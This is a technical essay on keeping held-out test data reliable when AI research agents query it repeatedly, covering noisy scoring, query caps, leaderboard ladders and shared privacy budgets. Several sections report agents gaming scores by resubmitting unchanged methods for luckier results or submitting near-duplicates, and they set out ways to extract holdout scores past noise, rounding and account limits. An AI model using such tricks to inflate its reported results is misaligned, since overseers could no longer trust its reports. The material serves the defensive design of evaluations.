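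Suppose the threshold is 4 points. If a model scores 91% in training and 90% on the holdout, the agent receives the answer 91% and learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If a model scores 97% in training and 90% on the holdout, the agent might receive the answer 90.8%, and the budget falls by 1.

The noise in step 3 matters because the comparison uses the holdout. An agent could otherwise work out the exact holdout score by adjusting a model until the result of the comparison flipped. With the noise, the privacy loss for the whole run is at most ε = 2B/(σn) for n held-out examples, however many times the two scores agree.

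The guarantee covers m adaptive queries, a tolerance τ and a failure probability β. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the true score until B candidates have overfitted the training set by more than τ/2. The holdout must have at least

n = O( ln(m/β)/τ² ) · min{ B, √( B·ln(ln(m/β)/τ) ) }

examples. The number of queries appears only inside logarithms, so a holdout can answer a number of queries exponential in its size. The number of overfitted candidates is much more restricted, and can grow only a little more slowly than n².

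The theorem's hidden constants are very large. For 50 queries, a budget of 50, a tolerance of 10 points and 95% confidence, the explicit version requires about 64 million held-out examples. It sets the noise level at about 0.013 points so that noise almost never spoils a comparison, but noise that small hides a single example's influence only in a very large holdout. Dwork and colleagues say the values in the proof are "not intended for direct application", and they used much larger noise in their own experiment.

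### The experiment on random labels

That experiment was the simulation described earlier, in which an analyst checked variables on the holdout and built a worthless classifier that scored over 63% on it. The training set and holdout each had 10,000 examples.

Dwork and colleagues then ran the same procedure through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 0.04 and noise of 0.01. The classifier's accuracy on the holdout stayed at about 50%, with essentially no overfitting. Each variable's correlation with the label varies by about 0.01 by chance, so the training and holdout values usually agreed to within the threshold. When they did, Thresholdout returned the training value, so the analyst couldn't pick out the variables that happened to fit the holdout.

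Refusing to answer queries would also have prevented overfitting, so the researchers ran a second test to see whether the analyst could still find a real signal through Thresholdout. In this test, 20 of the 10,000 variables were weakly predictive, and the analyst found a good classifier. However, the reported accuracy could be off by up to 4 points, because Thresholdout returns the training score whenever it differs from the holdout score by less than the threshold.

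In both tests, the mechanism prevented a known failure with far less data than the theorem requires. But each test involved only one round of selecting variables and one final classifier, so the results don't show how well the mechanism would work with an agent that revises its model hundreds of times.

### Models that fit their training data perfectly

Thresholdout saves budget only if training scores are usually close to holdout scores, but large neural networks often classify every training example correctly. Suppose an agent's models all score 100% in training and between 88% and 92% on the holdout. With a threshold of 4 points, nearly every query uses one unit of the budget. If the budget is 50, Thresholdout just adds noise to nearly every score and stops after about 50 queries.

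A model can fit its training data perfectly and still have an excellent true score, so a gap between its training and true scores is a poor indicator of whether the agent has overfitted the *holdout*.

The remedy is to compare the holdout with something better than the training set. Dwork and colleagues note that their theorem uses the training score only as a first estimate, and that any other source of estimates would work. One option is a separate *reference set* of examples that no model trains on, with scores the agent may see freely. The protected holdout is then used to check those scores.

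10,000 held-out examples could be split evenly into a reference set and a protected holdout. For a model with 90% accuracy, chance would typically make the two scores differ by only about 0.6 points. With a threshold of 2 points and small enough noise, the agent would use almost none of its budget until it had overfitted the reference set by about 2 points. The program could also use a one-sided test, which reduces the budget only when the reference score is too far above the holdout score.

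This arrangement has another drawback besides the smaller sets. Once a lucky change has entered the agent's best program, every later version has the same gap, and each new query may use up more of the budget. The program answering the queries could avoid this by subtracting the gap it has already revealed from later reference scores, since the theorem holds for any estimate.

A reference set also lets small errors through. A threshold of 2 points would miss both the 0.27-point bias in Zhang and Zhao's software and the one-point gap in the Kaggle insurance contest. The mechanism is better at detecting serious overfitting than at choosing between two candidates with close scores.

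### Resubmitting for a luckier score

An agent can remove added noise by repeating a query and averaging the answers. If each answer for the same model carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 100 answers has noise of only 0.1 points, because the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. Noise therefore only slows the agent down if nobody counts the answers. The theory does count them, and with Gaussian noise, 100 answers at 1 point use exactly as much of the privacy budget as one answer at 0.1 points.

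An agent that cares about its place on a leaderboard can use a simpler method and still gain: it can score the same model repeatedly and keep the highest score. The highest of 100 noisy scores is, on average, about 2.5 points too high, even though the model hasn't improved and the agent hasn't learned anything about the holdout.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, published by Anthropic in August 2026), agents looked for training methods that reduce faults such as deception and flattery in small language models. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. They trained each candidate model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator, which returned the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents could see a shared leaderboard but never the test examples.

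The researchers excluded 39 of the 1,601 submitted methods for cheating. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One lucky re-run of a method that already worked well reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 were among the methods the study reported as its best.

The noise in that study came from ordinary variation in scoring, not from noise added to protect the held-out data. Adding noise deliberately would increase the gain from repeating an experiment and reporting the best score. Repeating an experiment is good practice if the agent reports the average, and Chen and colleagues trained each idea from their human participants with three random seeds. Their monitor's rules prohibited reporting the best of several seeds or evaluation runs.

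That monitor was a language model that read the agents' full records, including their reasoning. It worked partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, and the researchers say they were not trying hard to avoid detection.

A scoring program can also remove the incentive to resubmit a candidate by storing its first answer and returning that answer every time. Resubmitting to average out the noise or to get a higher score then achieves nothing. If the program identifies a model by its file, however, an agent can get a new answer by changing one irrelevant number. Identifying the model by its predictions on the holdout is better, because edits that change no prediction then get the old answer. To stop an agent from getting new answers by retraining the same method with new seeds, the program would have to store answers by training code instead, and ignore the seed.

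An agent can get around all of these by submitting near-copies of the same predictions. On 5,000 examples, changing one prediction moves the accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, but the new score has fresh noise added. An agent that submits 100 such variants can average their scores and learn the original's holdout score to within about 0.1 points. An honest agent may do something similar unintentionally, for example by trying 20 nearly identical learning rates.

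The program could treat models as identical if they agree on 99% of their predictions, but it would then return a stored answer for many real improvements. It could also give near-copies nearly the same noise, most simply by assigning each held-out example a fixed random weight. However, an agent can overfit a weighted holdout just as easily as an ordinary one. Stored answers therefore help against repeated submissions of one model, but the guarantee still depends on counting every new noisy answer against the query budget.

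### Scoring on random subsamples

A program can also create noise by scoring each model on a few randomly chosen held-out examples. *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Blanc, 2023) proves that this keeps answers reliable if each answer also has few possible values. The program must draw a new subsample for every query, because a reused subsample is a smaller holdout, which is easier to overfit.

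The walk-through *Adaptive data analysis via subsampling* gives the bound behind this result. If query t uses w_t random examples and has r_t possible answers, the transcript's information about the n held-out examples is at most

4 · E[ Σ w_t·(r_t − 1) ] / n,

measured in natural units of about 1.44 bits each. The cheapest query draws one example and reports whether the model got it right, so that w = 1 and r = 2.

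Suppose a program scores 1,000 models on a holdout of 5,000 examples, and each score is the average of 100 single-example draws. The bound is then about 115 bits for the whole search, compared with up to 12,300 bits for 1,000 exact scores. The sampling adds noise with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points to the score of a model with 90% accuracy. The 115-bit bound applies to an average over possible outcomes, so by itself it doesn't rule out rare but severe overfitting. For single-example draws, Blanc proves a separate guarantee that holds with high probability.

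Subsampling probably doesn't suit leaderboards, according to the walk-through. Scores from small subsamples are noisier than scores from the full holdout, and finer answers use up the allowance faster. The Ladder can also handle far more submissions. However, each evaluation takes less compute with subsampling, which matters when scoring one example means running a large model for several minutes. An agent that resubmits a model can still average out the noise, but every draw counts towards the total.

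### How large the holdout has to be

The simplest alternative to adding noise is to split the holdout into separate slices and answer each query from an unused slice. The number of examples this needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of queries. With added noise, it grows only with the square root of the number of queries. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) established this rate, which no method can improve on in the worst case. Adding noise therefore needs fewer examples than splitting once there are enough queries, but how many is enough depends on the constants in the two rates.

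Jung and colleagues tightened those constants considerably. Their theorem for Gaussian noise gives the following numbers of adaptive queries, if every answer has to be within 10 points of the true score with 95% confidence:

| Held-out examples | One slice per query | Noisy answers from the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 15 | None |
| 150,000 | About 320 | About 320 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1,800 | About 11,500 |

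With 5,000 examples, the theorem can't guarantee that even one noisy answer is accurate to within 10 points. For 50 queries, its error bound is about 33 points. The counting argument's bound was about 21 points for 50 exact scores and 4.7 points for the one-bit ladder with seven improvements. At the holdout sizes most research agents use, coarse answers therefore have much stronger guarantees than noisy ones.

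Part of the trouble is that these theorems must hold against an agent that is trying to overfit. In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019) attacked the Gaussian method on 5,000 examples and produced errors within a factor of 2.5 of their own best upper bound, even with 50,000 queries. Better proofs therefore couldn't improve that bound by much. For Thresholdout, they found a wide gap between the proven bound and the error from the strongest attack they could devise, so it may be much safer than anyone has shown.

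Their solution, Guess and Check, tests guesses against hidden data instead of predicting the error in advance. One part of the data produces a guess for each score, with a margin of error. A second, hidden part is used to check the guess. If the two agree closely enough, the program releases the guess. Otherwise, it releases a rounded score from the hidden part and makes later checks stricter. Only failed checks reveal much, so the guarantee comes from counting the possible patterns of failures, as with the one-bit ladder. The guesses can come from any method, including Thresholdout.

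In simulations with up to 40,000 queries, Guess and Check outperformed using separate slices of the data on datasets of 2,000 examples or more. It also answered roughly a hundred times as many queries as the best earlier bounds for Gaussian noise allowed. Thresholdout on its own kept its errors within 10 points for all 40,000 queries once the dataset had more than 5,000 examples, although its theorem gives no useful guarantee at that size.

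The simulated analyst was fairly undemanding, however. It asked an adaptive question only when the query number was a perfect square, about 200 times in 40,000 queries, whereas nearly every query from a research agent is adaptive. The margins were also wide. In one run on 30,000 examples, the program widened its margin after each failed check, and just four failures took it from 6 points to 17. A guarantee with margins that wide would give little help to an agent choosing between models half a point apart.

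## Query budgets: what to count and when a cap works

Every guarantee described so far has a limit. The one-bit ladder's error bound covers 50 queries and seven improvements, Thresholdout stops answering once its budget B runs out, and noisy scores protect a holdout only if someone adds up how much each one reveals. The holdout's operator can set the limit in queries, released improvements, bits or privacy loss, and a search that looks modest in one unit can be far over the limit in another.

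### Four things to count

Queries are the easiest thing to count. When Blum and Hardt studied Kaggle, its main protection against overfitting was a limit on how often teams could resubmit. But under a plain cap on queries, 50 exact scores count the same as 50 pass-or-fail answers, although the exact scores can reveal more than ten times as much information.

Counting bits corrects for this. An agent that has received at most b bits can have seen at most 2^b transcripts, so the counting argument's error bound becomes

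ε = √( (b·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

For 5,000 examples and 95% confidence, a budget of 30 bits keeps the error within 5 points. How far 30 bits go depends on the kind of answer:

| Answer to each query | Most bits per answer | Queries for 30 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact accuracy | 12.3 | 2 |
| Accuracy rounded to a whole point | 6.7 | 4 |
| Pass or fail | 1 | 30 |
| One-bit ladder, at most seven improvements | About 0.3 on average | 98 |

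The last row shows the benefit of capping improvements as well as queries.

An improvement has to mean a gain over the best model so far, not over the previous one. Otherwise an agent could alternate between a good model and a bad one and record an improvement every second time. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* tested a reward that had this flaw because it counted gains and ignored losses. The reward totalled 1.42 while the model's real performance got slightly worse.

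Privacy loss is the natural unit for noisy scores, but there is no simple way to convert it to bits because, as Dwork and colleagues point out, neither limits the other. Suppose the pass mark is 4,500 right answers and a model gets exactly 4,500. Replacing one held-out example can turn the pass into a fail, so this single bit offers no privacy. A noisy score printed to ten decimals takes many bits but may reveal very little. To put both on one scale, Dwork and colleagues define *max-information*, the logarithm of the largest factor by which an answer can raise the probability of any particular holdout. It adds up over adaptive queries, so a holdout could give noisy scores early in a search and pass-or-fail answers later, with one running total for both. Their conversion from privacy loss to max-information works only for the strict form of differential privacy, with δ = 0.

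If an agent can only choose from 10,000 settings listed in advance, no cap is necessary because the ordinary union bound covers all of them. On 5,000 examples, every score is within 3.6 points of the true one, whether the agent makes ten queries or a million. Research agents lose this protection because they write new code.

### How privacy loss adds up

In lecture slides from OpenDP, a project that builds privacy software, a privacy budget starts with a total ε. The program subtracts the privacy loss from each answer and refuses any query that would exceed what remains. Queries can use different amounts of the budget. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) describes how to divide it as a value judgement, since giving more to one part of a system makes that part more accurate and leaves less for the others. An agent could use a little of the budget on very noisy scores while comparing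 quite different ideas, and keep most of it for one precise comparison at the end.

Under the simple rule, k answers that each have a privacy loss of ε have a total loss of kε. Suppose two holdouts differ in one example. Each noisy answer is slightly more probable under one of them, by a factor of at most e^ε. The simple rule assumes the worst case, in which every answer favours the same holdout. But some answers favour one and some favour the other, so the evidence partly cancels. The total behaves like a random walk with a slight drift, and a walk of k steps usually ends only about √k steps from its start.

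The sharper rule uses this. It allows a small probability δ′ that the evidence piles up further, and in return the total is at most

ε_total = ε·√(2k·ln(1/δ′)) + k·ε·(e^ε − 1).

For small ε, the first term dominates. Smith (2025) notes in *Advanced Composition* that the simple rule is the best anyone can prove if the guarantee allows no exceptions, so the square root requires accepting δ′.

The previous example of noise, with an average size of 1 point on 5,000 examples, had a privacy loss of 0.02 per answer. With δ′ at one in a million, the totals are:

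| Noisy answers | Simple rule | Sharper rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.34 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.7 |

The sharper rule is worse for short searches and starts to help after about 28 answers. Neither rule gives a useful guarantee in this example, because the bound on the overfitting gap is roughly e^ε − 1, which is already above 100% at a total ε of 0.76.

To keep the average gap to about 5 points over 50 answers, the total privacy loss has to stay near 0.05. That takes noise of 20 points per answer by the simple rule and 15 by the sharper one, which makes the answers useless to an agent. With 500,000 held-out examples, the same budget needs noise of only 0.2 or 0.15 points, which most searches could tolerate. Tighter accounting of the privacy loss can't make up for having fewer examples, because Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2015), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential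 Privacy*, worked out exactly how privacy degrades over adaptive queries and constructed mechanisms that degrade by the full amount.

### The limit of about n² queries

*Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) proves that no efficient program holding n examples can accurately answer more than about n³ adaptive queries. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowers the limit to about n². The queries in both papers ask how common some property is in the whole population, which includes asking for a model's accuracy.

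The proofs construct an agent that works out which examples are in the holdout. They borrow a tool against film piracy, the fingerprinting code. A distributor gives every customer a copy with its own pattern of watermarks, chosen so that even a pirated copy spliced together from several customers' copies betrays at least one of them. In the proof, the possible data points are the customers and the held-out examples are the pirates. Hardt and Ullman's agent proceeds as follows:

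1. It sends about n² queries, each of which assigns a 0 or a 1 to every possible data point according to the code.
2. The answers have to follow the held-out examples, so the pattern of answers identifies one of them.
3. The agent leaves that example out of its later queries and repeats the process to find another.
4. Once it knows nearly the whole holdout, it asks a question on which those examples are unlike the population, and the answer is badly wrong.

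That makes nearly n rounds of n² queries. Steinke and Ullman use a code that adapts to each answer, so the agent can identify all the examples in about n² queries in total. In both proofs the agent encrypts its queries, because unencrypted queries could give the program information about the population.

The limit depends on the standard assumption that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). It also requires data with too many dimensions for n examples to cover the possibilities. For very high-dimensional data, the limit holds even with unlimited computing power. An efficient differentially private program can answer roughly n² queries, so Steinke and Ullman conclude that a program for arbitrary adaptive queries "may as well be differentially private".

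A research agent is unlikely to reach this limit. The 25 million queries it allows on 5,000 examples would take about 160 years at the 18 trials an hour that Ning and colleagues' ten agents managed. The proof also assumes an agent that knows the population from the start, which is what a real agent is trying to learn about. The theorem is therefore a reason not to expect a perfect mechanism, but it is a poor guide to setting a cap.

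The limit doesn't apply to the Ladder because the attack needs an accurate answer to every query. With a one-point margin, the Ladder can release only about 100 new values, far too few to reveal thousands of examples. Blum and Hardt call the change in the goal "seemingly innocuous", but it means the limit applies to the number of released improvements instead of the number of queries.

### From a budget to a number of labels

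A team can calculate how many queries a fixed holdout supports, but it is often more practical to choose the number of queries first and calculate how many labelled examples they require. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that does this for continuous integration, the software practice of testing every change automatically before accepting it. Users specify a condition, such as "the new model is at least two points more accurate than the old one", along with an error tolerance, a reliability level and a number of tests. The system calculates how many labels to collect, tests each new model and reports to the developer only whether it passed.

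After H tests there are 2^H possible histories of passes and fails, so a union bound over all of them gives

n = (H·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

For 32 tests of whether accuracy exceeds a fixed mark, with 99.99% reliability, the requirements are:

| What the developer learns | Labels for ±5 points | Labels for ±1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all tests are over | 2,536 | 63,381 |
| Pass or fail, with a new test set after the first pass | 2,536 per set | 63,381 per set |
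| Pass or fail after every test | 6,279 | About 157,000 |
| Pass or fail, with a new test set every time | About 81,000 | About 2 million |

The developer gets the same feedback in the second row as in the third, but the second row has only 32 possible histories because the developer has heard nothing except "fail" while the test set is still in use. The drawback is that an early pass uses up the whole set, so the arrangement suits a high threshold that few models reach.

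When a test set reaches its limit, the system alerts developers that they need a new one, and they may then use the old examples freely. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels per 32 tests reasonable, because two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds per label.

Checking whether a new model beats the old one takes about four times as many labels as checking one model's accuracy, or about 640,000 for a tolerance of one percentage point. If the two models disagree on no more than 10% of examples, a sharper inequality cuts that to 67,000. The system can check the disagreement on unlabelled data, and people then need to label only the examples on which the models differ. The paper gives 2,188 labels per new model for this last method, but its formula covers a single test. I get about 6,800 with the allowance for 32 adaptive tests.

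The researchers tried the system on eight successive models from a contest on recognising emotions in messages. The test set had 5,509 items. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a two-point tolerance would have required more than 44,000 labels. Because successive models disagreed on less than 10% of the items, 5,509 labels were enough for that tolerance, or for one of 2.2 points with feedback after every test. All three conditions would have kept the second-last model, in line with its test accuracy. The developers had built the models without any of this feedback, so the trial checks the arithmetic but not how people respond to the feedback.

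A team that submits one model a day would take about a month to run 32 tests, while Ning and colleagues' agents would take under two hours. For 1,000 pass-or-fail tests, the formula requires about 140,000 labels at a tolerance of five points, because each extra test adds 139 labels. If the budget also stops the search after seven passes, about 9,800 labels suffice, because far fewer histories are possible. For fast agents, a cap on improvements is therefore much more useful than a cap on queries alone.

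### Why rounding stops one attack and not another

The simulated attack described earlier, from *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, shows how much the form of the answers matters under a generous cap of 8,000 queries on 200 held-out items. The attacker repeatedly adjusts a model based on its scores, which are losses on a scale from 0 to about 4.6. The overfitting gap is the progress on the held-out items minus the progress on fresh ones, and the attack succeeds if this gap exceeds 1.64. That threshold is twice the error that the union bound allows for 8,000 models fixed in advance, so a larger gap means that adapting to the scores caused substantial overfitting.

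The average gap was 3.24 with exact scores and 1.37 when each answer came from a fresh random subsample of the items. Subsampling counts as a successful defence in the paper because 1.37 is below the threshold, but that is still over 40% of the gap with exact scores. The gap was 0 with the Ladder and with rounded scores.

An exact zero suggests that the attacker never received a usable answer. This attack raises the score through a series of small changes. If each change moves the score by less than one rounding step, the reported score stays the same and the attacker can't tell a good change from a bad one. This explanation is an inference, because the paper doesn't give its rounding step.

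The same rounding can fail against the majority vote, which doesn't depend on small improvements. Suppose a program rounds accuracy on 200 yes-or-no labels to the nearest five points. Changing one answer moves accuracy by half a point, which the rounding nearly always hides. But roughly a quarter of random lists still score 55% or more after rounding, and those are the lists the vote needs. An attacker can therefore get around the rounding by changing many answers at once.

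The size of the holdout mattered as much as how queries were answered. With exact scores, the attack succeeded every time on up to 800 items and never on 3,200 or more. The comparison doesn't include an honest agent, so it doesn't measure how much the defences would hinder one. Releasing a single score at the end also gave a gap of 0, but an agent can't use that score to guide its search.

### Agents under a cap

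Real agents also change their behaviour when answers become scarce. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that worked in parallel on the AI safety problem of training a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. Methods were scored by the share of the performance gap they recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000.

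In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents didn't have the test labels, but they could send predictions to a server and get back a score as often as they liked. The researchers acknowledge that this made their test set in effect a validation set. Some agents gamed the score by exploiting quirks of the datasets, lucky runs or the scores themselves instead of solving the problem. The researchers report that they detected these entries and disqualified them.

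Wen and colleagues say a cap on submissions suppressed gaming only at very aggressive limits, such as around 10 submissions across hundreds of hours. At any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and still gamed the score. The paper mentions this only in passing and gives no figures, so it is unclear how much the tight cap slowed honest progress. But the claim is plausible, because a cap makes each answer more valuable, and a capable agent then saves its queries for whatever raises its score most. Even a tight cap guarantees little if the answers are exact, since ten exact accuracies on 5,000 examples still allow an error of 9.4 points in the worst case.

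The researchers learned more from testing on new datasets. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made performance worse on coding. A method that depends on one dataset can fail such a test no matter how few queries it took to develop.

A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a poor use of a small budget. The commenter asked Claude Fable to write a program that redraws images as polygons, let it submit 20 times to a hidden validation set, and told it that the real goal was to do well on a separate test set. The last 13 submissions were the same algorithm with different random seeds. This is one person's anecdote about a hobby project, and the prompt said the agent wasn't done until it had submitted 20 times, which may have encouraged it to fill the quota. The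 post reports similar behaviour in larger runs without such a quota, including one agent that decided its metric was mostly noise and then submitted more than ten near-duplicates in a row.

Capping submissions does little to reduce the bias from picking the highest score. The best of 13 equally good candidates scores about 1.7 standard deviations too high on average, and the best of 150 about 2.6, so cutting the number of candidates by more than 90% removes only about a third of the bias. In their August 2026 study, Chen and colleagues limited each run to 48 hours instead of capping submissions. They warn that their best result was biased upwards because it was the highest of roughly 150 scores. Scoring the winner once on untouched data removes this bias, however many candidates were scored.

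The program that answers the queries also has to enforce the cap, by counting queries and refusing any over the limit. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), the prompt tells the agent how many experiments it has left and asks it to stop after that. The paper calls this a soft constraint, and the number of experiments actually run varied. A soft constraint is fine for controlling costs, but the one-bit ladder's bound for 50 queries does not cover a fifty-first.

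When a cap works, it limits what the answers can reveal, even to an agent that is trying to cheat. It can't make the agent use its queries on good ideas, and it has no effect on shortcuts in the data that the agent can find without a score. It also covers only the answers it counts, which is a problem when several agents with separate budgets can share what they learn.

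## Sharing one budget among many parallel agents

A limit of 50 queries per agent works as intended only if the agents don't share the answers they receive. If they do, each agent's model can depend on every agent's answers, so the whole team counts as one user of the holdout.

*Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) proves a version of this for services in which language models look up documents in a shared database. Its lemma states that k cooperating accounts are equivalent to one adaptive analyst with k times as many queries, as long as all the accounts query the same data.

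Agents could avoid the problem by working alone, but this can make their results much worse. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave copies of a 27-billion-parameter language model 12 hours on each of 12 tasks. On one task, classifying the nodes of a graph, teams of ten with a shared forum averaged 79.0, while the best of ten isolated agents averaged 69.1. Teams also did better on seven of the other tasks.

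Isolating agents also takes more than removing the forum. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents worked on improving a language model after its initial training. They read each other's files 37 times in the first 15.8 hours, before any of them had written a note for a teammate. Later they began merging their models. Of the 32 checkpoints evaluated after hour 84, 28 built on training by all four agents, so keeping a separate account for each agent would have served no purpose by then.

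### Nine agents and 5,000 examples

Suppose nine agents, the number in Anthropic's April 2026 study with its shared forum, make 50 queries each on a holdout of 5,000 examples. They get one-bit answers, and each ladder stops after seven improvements. For a single agent, the bound that Bertran and colleagues derived allows an error of 4.7 points with 95% confidence. The same formula extends to nine agents. For the model behind a ladder's seventh improvement, it is

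ε = √( ln(2N/δ₇) / (2n) ) = √( ln(280·N) / 10,000 ),

because δ₇ = 0.05/7 and n = 5,000. Only N changes, the number of answer histories that could have led to the model.

If the agents never communicate, each one's final model depends only on the answers that agent received, which can form C(49, 6) = 13,983,816 possible histories. Because the best of the nine models is then chosen, the bound must cover all nine agents' possible histories, so N is about 126 million. Then ln(280·N) is 24.3, and the error bound is 4.9 points, only 0.2 points more than for a single agent.

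If the team shares one ladder, the program compares every submission with the team's best model and stops after 450 queries or seven improvements in total. The six improvements after the first can fall on any of the other 449 queries, so N is C(449, 6), or about 11 trillion. The logarithm is 35.7 and the bound is 6.0 points.

The third case has nine separate ladders and full sharing. Each agent has its own best score and its own seven improvements, but it also reads everyone else's answers. A model can then depend on all nine histories at once, so the numbers of possible histories multiply. N is 13,983,816⁹, or about 2 × 10⁶⁴, the logarithm is 153.7, and the bound is 12.4 points. Allowing for the choice of a winner among the nine adds 0.1 points.

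Teams that share internally but not with each other fall in between:

| Arrangement | Improvements allowed in total | Possible histories | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine isolated agents, best model picked at the end | 63 | 126 million | 4.9 points |
| Three isolated teams of three, one ladder per team | 21 | 41 billion | 5.5 points |
| One ladder for all nine | 7 | 11 trillion | 6.0 points |
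| Nine ladders, all answers shared | 63 | 2 × 10⁶⁴ | 12.4 points |

These are worst-case bounds, not predictions of the overfitting gap. Nine agents that share everything might overfit no more than one does. But with nine shared ladders, the team loses most of its guarantee, and it would need about 35,000 examples to restore the 4.7-point bound.

The shared ladder does better only because it allows just seven improvements. If it allowed 63, as the nine ladders do together, its bound would be 13.6 points. Nine agents could also use up all seven on the first day. Cutting the holdout into nine private slices doesn't help either. Answers about one slice reveal nothing about the others, so the agents could share freely, but each slice would have only about 555 examples and the bound would be 14.8 points.

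Small isolated teams look like a sensible compromise, and they may also be better at searching. Wang and colleagues found that 100 agents split into ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where they tried both. Ten teams produce ten results to choose from instead of one. Some of the study's tasks, such as writing proofs, have no held-out data to overfit, so this is evidence about search, not about how reliable the scores are.

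### Several accounts on one leaderboard

Contest organisers already know this problem in the form of contestants who open extra accounts. Zheng extended the Ladder's proof, which assumes one account per contestant, to M accounts. With a margin of η, M accounts can together produce about M/η new scores instead of 1/η, so a transcript takes about M times as many bits to describe. The resulting bound is

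leaderboard error = O( (M·log k / n)^(1/3) )

for k submissions and n held-out examples. To keep the same bound, the holdout has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts, but only slightly with the number of submissions.

This is an upper bound, so the actual damage may grow more slowly. But an attacker who opens a new account for every submission always gets a score back, because each account's first submission has no earlier score to beat. The Ladder then protects the holdout no better than an ordinary leaderboard. In Zheng's simulation of an ordinary leaderboard with 1,000 labels, the score of a majority vote of random guesses rose from 50% to about 80% within 1,000 submissions. A research agent that starts each helper with a fresh Ladder would create the same weakness, perhaps unintentionally.

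An attacker with two accounts can eventually get a perfect score on a leaderboard that shows exact ranks, even if it hides every score. The attacker submits random predictions from the first account, then uses the second to submit the same predictions with one changed. The ranks show which set is better. The attacker takes the better set, changes another prediction and submits it from the lower-ranked account. If that account overtakes the other, the attacker keeps the change, and otherwise undoes it, before trying the next prediction. Agents that see a shared ranking of their models have the same information as the attacker.

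Blum and Hardt suggested two ways to build a full leaderboard. The first runs one Ladder per team, which is simple but works only if nobody uses several accounts. The second runs one Ladder per rank. The program compares a new submission with the Ladder for first place, then second place and so on until it finds where the submission belongs, without needing to identify who sent it. A leaderboard with ten places has ten Ladders, however many accounts submit to it. Agents that all build on the single best model need only the first-place Ladder, which the whole team shares.

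### Filters and odometers

Agents that receive noisy scores also need a shared privacy budget. *Cookie Monster* (2024), a paper on measuring advertising without exposing users, proves that the privacy budgets of colluding parties add up, with an extra factor of two if they also use each other's public information. Suppose nine agents each have a privacy loss of 0.05, which limits the average overfitting gap to about 5 points. If they pool their answers, their combined loss is 0.45, and the limit rises to 57 points.

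*DProvDB* (2023), a database system for several analysts, sets a limit for each analyst and a limit on the total, in case they all collude. *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* (2026) has a stronger goal, that pooled answers should never leak more than the largest single budget allows. This is easy when every agent asks the same question. The program computes one noisy answer for the agent with the largest budget, then adds more noise to that answer for the others, so pooling the answers reveals no more than the least noisy one does. But research agents mostly submit different models, so this method would seldom help them.

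A team also rarely knows in advance how many queries it will make. It may stop early when a score looks good, or spend more of its budget on a promising idea. The tighter rule for adding up privacy loss, under which the total grows with the square root of the number of answers, assumes that the number of answers and the noise in each were fixed beforehand. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) show in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* that applying this rule afterwards to what the analysts actually did can give a wrong total, because an analyst who chooses when to stop can do so just when the privacy loss, which follows a random walk, is unusually large.

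They define two tools for unplanned queries:

- A *privacy filter* starts with a total budget. Before each answer, it either lets the query through or halts the search. With high probability, it halts before the loss exceeds the budget.
- A *privacy odometer* has no budget. After each answer, it gives an upper limit on the loss so far, and with high probability all these limits hold.

Adding up the losses is valid for both filters and odometers. A filter can also keep the square-root saving, with worse constants. An odometer's bound is sometimes slightly looser, because it must hold wherever the analyst stops. Ignoring constants, the extra factor is at most √(log log n) for n examples, or about 1.5 for 5,000 examples.

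A filter is more useful than an odometer for a team that wants a guarantee at the end, because an odometer can only show that the agents have already used too much budget. The whole team must share one filter, and it has to reserve budget for each query before answering. Otherwise, two agents could ask at the same moment when only enough budget remains for one query, and both would get an answer.

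### Who gets the next query

A filter limits the total budget used but doesn't determine who can use it. In *Privacy Budget Scheduling*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2021) treat this as a scheduling problem and build their solution into Kubernetes, software that assigns jobs to machines in data centres. Unlike a processor, which is free again when a job ends, privacy budget can't be reused, so an ordinary scheduler that hands out everything available would leave nothing for later jobs.

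Their scheduler divides each data block's budget into N fair shares and unlocks one share whenever a new job requests that block. It serves the smallest demand first and gives each job its full demand or nothing. Suppose a fair share is 1 unit. A job that needs 1.5 units arrives first and has to wait. A second job, which needs 1 unit, unlocks another unit and is served before it. When a third job arrives, 2 units are available, and the first job gets its 1.5 unless the third job needs less and leaves too little.

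Any of the first N jobs that requests no more than a fair share gets its request immediately. A job that requests more than it needs only moves down the queue, so overstating demand doesn't help. The proof covers misstated demand but doesn't cover jobs that split themselves up. An agent that can start copies of itself could unlock a new share with each copy.

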